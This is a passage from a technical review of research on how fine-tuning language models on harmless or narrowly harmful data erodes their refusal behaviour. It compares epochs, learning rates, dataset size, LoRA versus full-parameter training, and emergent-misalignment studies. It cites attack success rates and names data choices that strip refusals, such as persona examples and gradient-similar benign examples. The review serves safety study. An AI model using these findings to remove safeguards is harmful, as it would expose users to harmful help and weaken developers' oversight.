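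Between one and five epochs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score fell by 0.44, or about 145 points over 330 answers. The number of answers scoring 5 fell by 29. Even if all 29 had dropped to a score of 1, they would account for only 116 points, so some of the less harmful answers must have become milder too. The model's answers moved towards the bottom of the scale, rather than just slipping slightly from the top score. GPT-4 gives low scores to refusals but also to vague generalities, which an overfitted model might often produce.

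### The learning rate changes the effect

Kim and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs at two learning rates. At $5\times10^{-5}$, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high regardless of the number of epochs. At $2\times10^{-5}$, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs, while the MT-Bench score stayed at about 3.9 or improved slightly. They suggest that the higher rate pushes the model out of its safety basin early in training and it never returns, while the lower rate lets it settle in a region that is both safe and useful.

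They offer this as a reason why Qi and colleagues found that epochs mattered little. That doesn't quite fit, because Qi and colleagues used the lower rate for their Llama-2 runs on Alpaca. At that rate, Kim and colleagues saw the ASR nearly halve, while Qi and colleagues saw harm fall by at most about a fifth. The two teams used different batch sizes and safety tests, and either difference could explain the gap.

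Neither 15.56% nor 8.56% corresponds to a whole number of answers out of the 520 AdvBench prompts, so at least one may be a misprint, or the test may have differed from the usual one. Kim and colleagues also give two MT-Bench scores for default training on Dolly, 3.88 and 4.46, although the ASR is 15.96% both times. A half-point difference in utility may therefore mean very little.

Still, their result is hard to explain by overfitting alone. If they scored these runs by keywords, as they did for their main results, a garbled answer would usually count as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. Models that had only lost the ability to write good answers should therefore have looked less safe on this test. Under keyword scoring, a falling ASR means more answers contained a phrase from the keyword list. Most of these phrases signal refusal, but the list also includes "Hello!"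 and "illegal", which can appear in a compliant answer.

### Eighty runs of five epochs

The broadest evidence comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who fine-tuned chat versions of four models: Llama-3.2 with one billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with eight billion, and Qwen-3 in sizes of four and eight billion. They used five harmless datasets:

- **Alpaca**, a cleaned subset with 12,750 training examples
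- **GSM8K**, 7,473 school mathematics problems with worked answers
- **Science10k**, 8,500 science questions with written reasoning
- **ARC**, 2,201 school science questions with one-letter answers
- **BoolQ**, 9,064 true-or-false questions about short passages

For each pairing of model and dataset, the researchers tried four versions of LoRA, combining two ranks with two choices of which layers to adapt, for a total of 80 runs. Each run lasted five epochs, and they tested the model after every epoch, which gave them 400 fine-tuned models to compare.

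They kept the other settings fixed, using AdamW with a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, a short warmup and then linear decay. The effective batch size was normally 16 but was sometimes cut to 8 or 4 when a run needed too much memory, so differences between datasets may partly reflect batch size. They asked each model 1,840 harmful questions and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. They also measured accuracy on held-out questions for every dataset except Alpaca, whose open-ended answers have no simple scoring rule.

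Harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell. Accuracy kept rising for nearly every model and task, although the larger models gained less. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. Qwen-3-4B, which started with an unusually high harmfulness rate of 27.0%, became safer on average. Only Llama-3.2-1B became more harmful on average.

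The last epoch usually gave the highest accuracy, so a developer would probably choose it. The next table shows the harmfulness rate of the most accurate model for each task, whichever epoch and LoRA version it came from.

| Model | Before training | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
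| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

On GSM8K and Science10k, where answers contain written reasoning, harm rose in four of the eight cases, by less than two percentage points each time. Accuracy rose much more. On Science10k, for example, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48% to 74% and Qwen-3-8B from 24% to 78%. These models had clearly learned their tasks, so their low harm can't be explained by training that had almost no effect.

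In each run, the learning rate decayed linearly after warmup, so the first two epochs account for about 62% of the total step size and the fifth for only 4%. Harm rose while the updates were large and fell as they shrank. The model may have recovered because it saw the data again or because smaller updates let its weights settle. Separate runs of one to five epochs, each with its own full decay, would help distinguish these explanations, as would a five-epoch run at a constant rate.

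### One-word answers and conflicting tests

The two highest figures in the table, 48.7% and 35.8%, come from Qwen models trained to answer with a single letter. Harm scores for the Qwen models swung widely from epoch to epoch on ARC and BoolQ, far outside the range for the other datasets, likely in part because Llama Guard has trouble judging one-word answers. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on BoolQ for help destroying evidence of a murder, it answered "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked this as unsafe.

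That answer helps nobody, but the original model's was worse, because it began with a refusal and then gave tips anyway. Llama Guard's training data presumably included few such exchanges, so its verdicts on them are unreliable. It rated the Qwen-3-4B models as more harmful the higher their perplexity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard was rating models as unsafe when they were actually less capable.

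They suggest rewriting safety questions to match the format of the task, so that a model trained on multiple choice gets harmful multiple-choice questions. This would test the behaviour users are likely to meet. They also cite evidence that phrasing harmful requests as multiple choice can bypass refusals, so the rewritten questions could expose problems that ordinary tests miss.

The judges sometimes disagreed even about fluent answers. For models trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard's harmfulness ratings and the SORRY-Bench model's compliance ratings tracked each other more closely when the models were larger. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think smaller models may write less coherent answers, which confuse the judges. In one of their examples, Llama-3.2-1B, after training on Alpaca, was asked about secretly making food harmful and rambled about cooking and bitterness. Llama Guard marked the answer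 as unsafe, though it would be little use to a poisoner. The original model had refused, so some safety behaviour was still lost.

For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca, GSM8K or Science10k, harm generally fell over the epochs on all four sets of test questions, so the downward trend looks fairly solid for this model. But whether harm fell all the way back to the original model's level depended on the test set. After GSM8K training, harm ended well below that level on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 prompts that GPT-4o had classified as showing harmful intent. (The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 78.)

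### An earlier test on task data

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, tested extra epochs on a task with fixed answers. They trained Llama-2 7B Chat on PIQA, a set of 16,113 questions about everyday physical common sense. In the usual format, one epoch raised accuracy from 70% to 81% and left the attack success rate on AdvBench at 0%. More epochs raised accuracy further and left harm at about the same level.

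They concluded that well-meaning users are unlikely to make a model harmful with this kind of data. The later results on GSM8K and Science10k are broadly consistent with that. However, they trained at $2\times10^{-5}$, a tenth of the rate Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, and mostly on a single older model. The conclusion may not hold everywhere, because harm rose for Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ, unless that rise is another case of a judge misreading one-word answers.

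Eiras and colleagues also built versions of PIQA that an attacker might use. In one, another language model rewrote each question as a command and each answer as a full sentence, which raised the ASR to 64% after one epoch. With more epochs, both the ASR and the accuracy fell substantially, probably because the model lost ability. The researchers suggest that the varied wording of the rewritten examples could have caused both declines. The runs were adversarial by design, and they used only 1% of the data, about 160 examples, so they don't show what repetition does on a large dataset.

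### Recovery, lost ability or judge error

If measured harm falls late in training, the model could have recovered and gone back to refusing. It could also have lost ability, so that it still tries to help but does so badly. Or the judge could be wrong, and the answers are no less harmful than before. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe their result as a recovery but say its mechanism is "not yet clear". Each explanation predicts different results on measurements other than the harm score.

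| Explanation | Refusals of harmful requests | Answers to similar harmless requests | Harm as scored by careful human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recovery | Rise | Stay good | Falls |
| Lost ability | Do not rise | Get worse | Falls |
| Judge error | May not change | May not change | Does not fall |

The harmless requests would need to resemble the harmful ones in form and difficulty. Accuracy on mathematics is a poor substitute for them, because a model can improve at arithmetic while getting worse at writing step-by-step instructions. The harmless requests would also show whether a model had become reluctant to answer anything that sounds dangerous, which a rising refusal rate alone would not.

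It may seem strange that harmless data could bring refusals back at all. Guo and colleagues offer a reason to think it possible. They looked inside a safety-trained model before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, using a method called the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next words. For a harmful prompt $x$ and layer $\ell$, they calculated

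$$m_\ell(x) = r_\ell(x) - c_\ell(x)$$

where $r_\ell(x)$ is the highest score for any word that typically begins a refusal, and $c_\ell(x)$ is the highest score for any word that typically begins a compliant answer. A positive margin means refusal is winning. Before fine-tuning, the average margin became positive in the last layers. Afterwards the refusal scores still rose through the network, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive.

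Benign fine-tuning had outweighed the refusal signal without erasing it. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restored refusals, and that starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the ASR by 50% without changing any weights. A modest shift in the balance might therefore be enough to bring refusals back. But extra passes over GSM8K don't push the model directly towards refusing, as safety examples and refusal phrases do. Tracking the margin over successive epochs would be a good test of real recovery, but Guo and colleagues did not do this. The margin should return above zero if the model has recovered, and stay negative if it has only become less able. The measure would need care with models trained on ARC, because the first word of their answers is often just a letter.

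The evidence points to different explanations for different models. Some real recovery seems likely for the 8-billion-parameter models on tasks with written answers, because the two judges agreed best on large models and the decline appeared in all four question sets for Llama-3.1-8B. If Kim and colleagues scored ASR by keywords, the fall they measured also fits real recovery better than lost ability.

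The results for Llama-3.2-1B look more like lost ability. When it was trained on Alpaca, its compliance rose overall between the first and fifth epochs while its harmfulness fell, as expected if the model tries to answer but does so poorly. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) also attributes some late falls in non-English compliance to lost ability. For the models trained on ARC and BoolQ, judge error is too large to establish whether the measures rose or fell over epochs.

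None of these explanations justifies relying on extra epochs to restore safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues' models were still far more harmful after five epochs than before fine-tuning, and Kim and colleagues saw no recovery at the higher learning rate. Repeated passes over a tiny dataset can do even more damage.

### Narrow harmful data

Extra epochs are riskier when the training answers are harmful, because each pass trains the model on the harmful behaviour again. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became less safe over successive epochs on a mixture of GSM8K and harmful examples. The harmful examples mean this was not benign fine-tuning, although most developers would recognise GSM8K itself as harmless.

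Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as poor financial advice or insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts. This is called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model trained on risky financial advice generally became more misaligned as its training loss fell, and that changing the learning schedule made no meaningful difference.

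Stopping early can help in these cases. In the insecure-code experiments in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models had learned 93% of the task on average before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have prevented misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. With harmless data, however, stopping early could make the model less safe. Stopping one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs after the second epoch might have left the model near its least safe point, with lower accuracy.

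Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether a constraint during training could permanently prevent emergent misalignment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,900 examples of deliberately incorrect financial advice. After one epoch without the constraint, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

To build the constraint, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features in the 20th of the model's 32 layers that could both cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when reversed in the misaligned one. They chose 20 of these and added a penalty to the training loss:

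$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$$

The penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$ applies only when a chosen feature moves in the direction linked to misalignment, past its level in a frozen copy of the original model. It grows with the square of the excess, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. With one epoch of training, misalignment fell to 21% at $\lambda = 10^3$ with almost no loss of coherence, and to 2.8% at $\lambda = 10^5$, where 12% of answers were incoherent.

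With more epochs, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three ways this could happen:

- **The features changed meaning.** They think this unlikely, because the autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activity well after long training.
- **Later layers worked around the penalty.** They froze layers 21 to 32 so that these could not adapt, and misalignment returned anyway.
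- **The model used other features at or before layer 20.** When they replaced the relapsed model's layer-20 activity with the original model's as it wrote each word, the misalignment disappeared. A new search also found further features in that layer that could control misalignment, and penalising these as well kept it consistently lower over several epochs.

The last explanation therefore has the best support. The relapse also has an obvious cause in the data. Every pass rewards bad advice, so training favours any way of avoiding the penalty that helps the model give such advice. Harmless examples provide no such reward, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that a model that recovers late in benign fine-tuning will lose its safety again. It does show why a developer should check the data for bad advice before adding epochs.

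## Dataset size and repeated passes over small datasets

A larger harmless dataset does not reliably erode safety behaviour more than a smaller one. Guo and colleagues' Llama-3.1 model lost most of its refusals after training on 100 ordinary examples, while one of Kim and colleagues' models kept almost all of them after training on 50,000. Much of this difference comes from the content of the examples. The effect of dataset size is harder to isolate, because changing the number of examples also changes either the amount of training or how often each example repeats.

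### Size, updates and repeats

If the number of epochs stays fixed, dataset size determines the number of updates. Guo and colleagues' ordinary runs had 25 updates with 100 examples and 1,250 with 5,000, so any difference between the two models could come from the extra updates rather than the extra examples. If the number of updates stays fixed instead, dataset size determines how often the model sees each example. At a batch size of 20, 500 updates could mean one pass over 10,000 different examples or 100 passes over the same 100.

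Small datasets also represent their source less well. The average gradient of 100 random examples is typically ten times further from the average for the whole source than that of 10,000 examples. Unlike the noise in a single batch, this error recurs in every epoch, at least until the model has fitted the examples. Results from small datasets should therefore depend more on which examples they contain.

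### A peak at 50 to 100 selected examples

Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on different numbers of harmless Dolly examples, taking those their risk score ranked highest. Harm peaked at around 50 to 100 examples, then gradually declined as they added more. They suggest that larger selections dilute the effect because a greater share of the examples is unrelated to harmfulness.

The ranking alone could produce the same curve. Examples were added in order of score, so each was less risky, by that measure, than the ones before it. Average risk therefore fell as the dataset grew, and if the researchers kept their usual five epochs, the number of updates rose too. The decline doesn't show that a larger dataset of equally risky examples would do less harm.

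Their results for whole datasets are more informative. The table gives average harm scores out of 5 on HEx-PHI. The original model scored 1.18.

| Training data | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 100 highest-ranked examples | 3.71 | 3.47 |
| 100 random examples | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| Whole dataset | 1.61 | 1.38 |

The 100 highest-ranked Dolly examples make up only 0.7% of the full dataset of 14,624 examples. Comparing 100 random examples with the full dataset comes closer to isolating the effect of size, and harm was slightly higher with the full dataset for both datasets tested. However, each average comes from three runs, and the standard deviation for the full Dolly dataset is 0.29, so the increase is suggestive at best.

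The riskiest examples can make a model more harmful even when they are a small minority of the dataset. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,000 Dolly examples, 20 of them (1%) selected for risk and the rest random. This made the model significantly more harmful than fine-tuning on a purely random set did. A random set of that size would already contain about 14 of the 100 riskiest examples, so adding 20 was not a drastic change.

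Other evidence also points to the composition of the dataset. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), He and colleagues (2024) chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Training on them raised the attack success rate (ASR) to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Lists, bullet points and mathematics questions were over-represented among the risky examples. Guan and colleagues also drew random sets of 100 examples according to answer length, and answers shorter than four tokens (words or pieces of words) were especially damaging. They tested this effect on only one HEx-PHI category, or 30 prompts, and the resulting models gave answers too short to be of much practical use.

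### Random examples give conflicting results

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the effect of dataset size in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 and 100 Alpaca examples, and searched its answers to 100 AdvBench prompts for refusal phrases. The attack success rate (ASR) was 53% after training on 10 examples, 91% after 50 and 94% after 100.

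Wei and colleagues say they followed Qi and colleagues' setup. If that includes the five epochs and batch size of 10 that Qi and colleagues used for small harmful datasets, the three models received 5, 25 and 50 updates, so the curve could reflect the number of updates as easily as the number of examples.

These figures differ sharply from Guan and colleagues' average score of 1.13 after training the same model on 100 random Alpaca examples. Scoring alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Each answer that scores above the minimum of 1 adds at least one point to the total, so at most 13% of answers did so, whereas 94% of answers in the other experiment contained no refusal phrase. The 13% ASR that He and colleagues found for random examples is much closer to the lower result. Differences in training settings, test prompts or the choice of examples could all contribute, and a developer can't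 safely assume that 100 random examples are either harmless or disastrous.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, choosing low-risk examples helped somewhat, but not nearly enough to make these training settings safe. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, according to He and colleagues' ranking, gave an ASR of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. The lowest 100 in Guan and colleagues' ranking gave 66.7%. In a version of the model with 10,000 extra safety examples in its training, those supposedly safer examples did more harm than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

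### Why some size curves are flat

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six models on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as released, and versions of each that they had first trained on 256 or 10,000 safety examples. With full-parameter fine-tuning, the ASR was already about 60% or higher after 100 examples. It was lower after 5,000 examples in five of the six models, usually by a few percentage points.

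Most of the safety behaviour was already gone, so a larger dataset could do little further damage. A loss of general ability may also have hidden some harm, since the released Llama model scored 55.0% on the MMLU exam after fine-tuning on 100 examples but only 28.0% after 5,000.

The LoRA runs started from a much lower level of harm, and there the ASR rose with dataset size in all six cases:

| Extra safety training | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
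|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 44.8% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 256 examples | 24.5% | 58.8% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

These runs used five epochs and a batch size of 32, so the larger dataset required about 780 updates and the smaller one 16. Before fine-tuning, the two released models had ASRs of 6.2% and 7.3%. Both were slightly safer after fine-tuning on 100 examples, perhaps because so few updates barely changed them. Testing this recipe on a small sample would have badly misled a developer about the safety of the full Llama run.

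Wei and colleagues froze the weights that mattered most for safety, but this protection also weakened with more training examples. Freezing about two-thirds of the model's weights reduced the ASR from 53% to 23% when they trained on 10 examples, but only from 94% to 89% when they trained on 100.

Studies that track safety during a run disagree about when most of the loss occurs. Wang and colleagues measured the safety of Qwen3-8B during LoRA training on 5,000 Dolly examples, using a reward model (a model trained to score answers). The score fell from about 5 to 4 early on, then dropped sharply to below 1.

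The loss came sooner in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Among runs that ended with clearly weaker refusals, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage points over 200 updates, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 updates. At a batch size of 8, the model had seen only 200 examples by then. The two teams used different measures, and a score averaged over answers need not fall at the same pace as the share of refusals.

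### Large datasets that do no harm

Kim and colleagues compared Dolly and Alpaca with two samples of ORCA, chosen to match them in size, again using keyword scores on AdvBench.

| Training data | Examples | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 15.96% | 3.88 |
| ORCA | 15,000 | 0.0% | 4.83 |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| ORCA | 50,000 | 0.19% | 5.04 |

The model fine-tuned on the larger ORCA sample gave one compliant answer, and the model fine-tuned on the smaller sample gave none. At a batch size of 16, the larger sample takes more than 3,000 updates per epoch, so neither a large dataset nor a long run is enough to erode safety behaviour. The ORCA models also scored at least as well on MT-Bench as the Dolly and Alpaca models, so they had not stayed safe by losing their usefulness.

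It is unclear why fine-tuning on ORCA weakens safety so little. Kim and colleagues measured how closely each dataset resembled a public safety dataset, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. ORCA scored highest, at 0.013, compared with 0.005 for Alpaca and 0.002 for Dolly, but they considered the resemblance too weak to be the full explanation. Another possible explanation is that ORCA's answers include some refusals, which Qi and colleagues and Guan and colleagues removed from the data they used.

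Cao and colleagues held dataset size constant across many more models, using 1,600 examples and a single pass of 200 updates in every run. They trained seven chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with LoRA, three times on each of five datasets, and had a judge model label the answers to 288 harmful requests. Compliance with these requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs on Alpaca, in 18 of 21 on Dolly and in 15 of 21 on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions. On GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compliance stayed within a few points of the original level, except in OLMo-2-13B, where it rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K.

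Dataset size, the number of updates and the number of repeats were the same in every case, so they cannot explain these differences. The exception also shows that a dataset's effect depends on the model, so nobody can certify GSM8K as safe for every model.

With the same model and dataset, changing only the random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Small differences between single runs on datasets of different sizes are therefore weak evidence that size matters. Training on Alpaca harmed safety slightly more than training on Dolly in Kim and colleagues' table, and also when Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on each for one epoch (16.1% against 12.1%). Alpaca is more than three times as large as Dolly, but a gap of a few points could also come from the datasets' content or from chance.

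### Repeating ten examples

Qi and colleagues tested repeated passes over a ten-example dataset that they had designed as an attack. The examples gave the model an obedient persona but contained nothing explicitly harmful. They used the same persona when testing the models before and after training. The table gives the share of fully harmful answers.

| Model | Before training | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
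|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo ended up mostly safe or thoroughly unsafe depending on the number of epochs. Llama-2 had lost most of its safety after three epochs and got no worse after five. But when the researchers trained on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the number of epochs hardly mattered.

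The number of updates may explain why these results differ. With ten examples and a batch size of 10, Llama-2 received one update per epoch, so its three persona runs had 3, 5 and 10 updates. One epoch over 100 examples at that batch size already takes 10 updates, so the effect of further training on the larger dataset may have levelled off by the end of the first epoch.

Llama-2's results on explicitly harmful data fit this. Five epochs on 10, 50 and 100 examples gave 5, 25 and 50 updates, and harmfulness rates of 50.0%, 80.3% and 80.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was already 88.8% with 10 examples and reached 91.8% with 100. OpenAI chose the batch size for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its updates are harder to count. The content of the data matters too, since explicitly harmful answers teach harmful behaviour more directly than a persona does.

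*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar plateau for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on deliberately misaligned answers. The model's average misalignment rate was 31.9% after one epoch, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that training on harmless data for three epochs instead of one also seldom changed English compliance rates much.

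Training settings can greatly affect how much safety behaviour a model loses, even with only ten training examples. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on a persona dataset of this size and got an attack success rate of 45.77% with their default settings and 0.0% with their best ones. The MT-Bench score was 3.03 in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the model trained with the best settings learned the persona.

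### Separating size from updates

A direct test would train models on random samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples from one dataset, once for 500 updates and again for 5,000, with the batch size and learning rate schedule held fixed. If only the number of updates matters, all three sizes should reduce safety equally after 500 updates. If repetition causes the loss, the models trained on 100 examples should lose the most. Each size would need several different samples, because small samples vary a lot.

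*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) comes close to this design, using an attack based on preference tuning (training a model to favour one answer over another). The researchers tracked the attack success rate over successive updates for one, five and ten harmless examples, and it rose to similarly high levels in all three cases. Over that small range, continued training mattered more than adding different examples. The result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of examples, where the data don't all push the model in an attacker's chosen direction.

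## Full-parameter fine-tuning compared with LoRA

LoRA does not reliably preserve more safety behaviour than full-parameter fine-tuning. When the training data was harmless, LoRA weakened safety behaviour more than full-parameter fine-tuning in one study and less in two others. Other settings changed along with the method, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

### Two expectations

LoRA's formula limits the rank of an update but not its size. Kim and colleagues expected LoRA to protect safety because, in their description, it "explicitly constrains the norm of parameter updates", meaning their overall size. If models lose safety as their weights move away from the original, a smaller update should do less damage. Their description would be more defensible if it said only that LoRA updates are often small at the settings people use.

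One could also expect the opposite, that a low-rank update is enough to remove refusals. The argument in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) starts from earlier findings that one or a few directions in a model's activations largely control whether it refuses. If so, an adapter that can change every matrix along eight directions has more than enough capacity to do this.

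Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *Safe LoRA* that fine-tuning with very small adapters can cause a model to lose safety behaviour. They added rank-8 adapters to two attention matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, for a total of about 4.2 million trainable parameters, or 0.06% of the model. After five epochs of training on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the share of answers to harmful prompts that contained no refusal phrase rose from 3.0% to 95.8%.

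Hsu and colleagues' results on harmless data suggest that the loss of safety can come from a small part of the update. Training on 1,000 dialogue summaries raised the model's summarising score (its word overlap with a reference summary) from 34% to 49.6%, and the attack success rate (ASR) from 3.0% to 9.7%. They then took 7 of the 64 adapted matrices (about 11%) and projected the update in each onto the difference between the weights of Meta's chat model and those of its base model. The ASR fell to 3.9%, while the summarising score was 51.0%. Most of the lost safety had therefore come from changes that the model did not need for its task.

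So LoRA can remove safety behaviour, but these experiments don't show whether it removes more or less than full-parameter training does on the same data.

### Results that disagree

The table collects the direct comparisons. The measures differ between studies, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Study and model | Training data | Measure | Full-parameter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
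| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | Fully harmful answers | 16.1% | 25.2% |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Dolly | ASR, keywords | 15.96% | 3.72% |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | ASR, judge model | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | ASR, judge model | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 10 persona examples | Fully harmful answers | 72.1% | 67.3% |
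| Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 100 harmful examples | Fully harmful answers | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Hsu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 100 harmful examples | ASR, keywords | 95.5% | 95.8% |

When the training data is explicitly harmful, LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning cause nearly the same loss of safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues, acting as attackers, searched for the settings that worked best. For the 100 harmful examples, they used a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and ten epochs for LoRA, and $5\times10^{-5}$ and five epochs for full-parameter training. LoRA nearly matched full-parameter training with a learning rate 20 times as high and twice as many updates.

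The higher learning rate was not essential. Hsu and colleagues used a rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 5 for both full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA, and the two models differed by a single answer out of 330. They describe full-parameter training as more damaging because its average harm score was higher, but the difference was small (4.71 against 4.66 out of 5). When nearly every refusal has gone, a test can't show which method would have removed them sooner. Fine-tuning on harmless data usually removes far fewer refusals, so the first four rows matter more to a developer using such data.

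### Batch size explains most of the gap on Alpaca

Qi and colleagues followed official recipes that use different batch sizes for full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA, but one full-parameter run in their batch-size grid has the same batch size as the LoRA run.

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Fully harmful answers | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 128 | 16.1% | 1.79 |
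| Full-parameter | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 16 | 23.6% | 2.18 |
| LoRA | $10^{-4}$ | 16 | 25.2% | 2.18 |

At a batch size of 16, the average harm scores are identical. The gap in fully harmful answers shrinks from 30 to 5 (83 against 78), which is well within sampling error for 330 prompts and smaller than the typical difference between random seeds in Cao and colleagues' runs. The comparison that seemed to be the strongest evidence against LoRA therefore shows little difference between the two methods.

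This still doesn't show that the two methods erode safety equally, because the LoRA run used five times the learning rate. Whether that made it harsher or gentler than the full-parameter run depends on how learning rates convert between the two methods. Qi and colleagues also give no utility scores for these models and omit the rank and the scaling constant $\alpha$ from their list of key settings.

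Hsu and colleagues got a similar result for LoRA on Alpaca, with an average harm score of 2.25, though they used half the learning rate, a batch size of 5 and five epochs. They also report an ASR of 86.7% for this model, which is hard to reconcile with such a low average. All four of their ASR figures for Alpaca correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 30, so they may have used only 30 prompts. The average score is safer to rely on.

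### The missing settings on Dolly

Kim and colleagues report no learning rate, batch size, rank or $\alpha$ for their LoRA run, so the same test is impossible on their results. Their full-parameter baseline had an effective batch size of 16. If the LoRA run used the same hardware and defaults, batch size would not explain the difference, and learning rate would be the obvious candidate.

Their default learning rate was $2\times10^{-5}$. If they also used it for LoRA, they trained the adapter at a fifth of the rate Qi and colleagues used on Alpaca, and the adapter might have stayed safe because it learned little from Dolly.

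The other scores fit this possibility without establishing it:

| Model trained on Dolly | AdvBench ASR | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, default | 15.96% | 57.5% | 80.5% | 32.6 |
| Full-parameter, best tuned | 4.62% | 48.9% | 74.8% | 37.2 |
| LoRA | 3.72% | 44.4% | 73.3% | 42.8 |

Lower is better in the harmful columns, which count unsafe answers, and higher is better in the last two columns. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Dolly does not teach this directly, so a higher score may mean that LoRA changed the original model less. The LoRA model also did worse than the default model on harmless prompts, which suggests it had become, or remained, more reluctant to answer prompts that look suspicious.

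Kim and colleagues call LoRA's utility competitive, but they give no MT-Bench score for this model and did not test it on held-out Dolly questions. The table also doesn't measure how well the model learned its training data.

LoRA's lead over the best tuned full-parameter model on AdvBench is too small to mean much. LoRA gave about 19 or 20 compliant answers, against 24 for the tuned model. The LoRA count is approximate because the reported rate of 3.72% does not correspond to a whole number of answers and may be a misprint. LoRA's lead on harmful WildJailbreak prompts is more substantial, but full-parameter training can still recover most of LoRA's apparent advantage with better settings.

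A low attack success rate is not typical after LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data. Cao and colleagues used LoRA for all their Alpaca runs, and every run made the model clearly more compliant with harmful requests.

### Equal learning rates do not mean equal training

Using the same learning rate for both methods usually trains LoRA less than full fine-tuning, so it isn't a fair test. To see why LoRA trains less, suppose an adapter on a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix has rank 8 and $\alpha = 16$. In the usual set-up, the entries of $A$ start at random values between $-1/64$ and $1/64$, with a typical size of 0.009, and $B$ starts at zero.

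The first AdamW update moves each entry of $B$ by about $\eta$, the learning rate. It leaves $A$ almost unchanged, because $A$ has no effect on the output while $B$ is zero. Each entry of the weight matrix then changes by the sum of eight small products with mixed signs, multiplied by $\alpha/r$:

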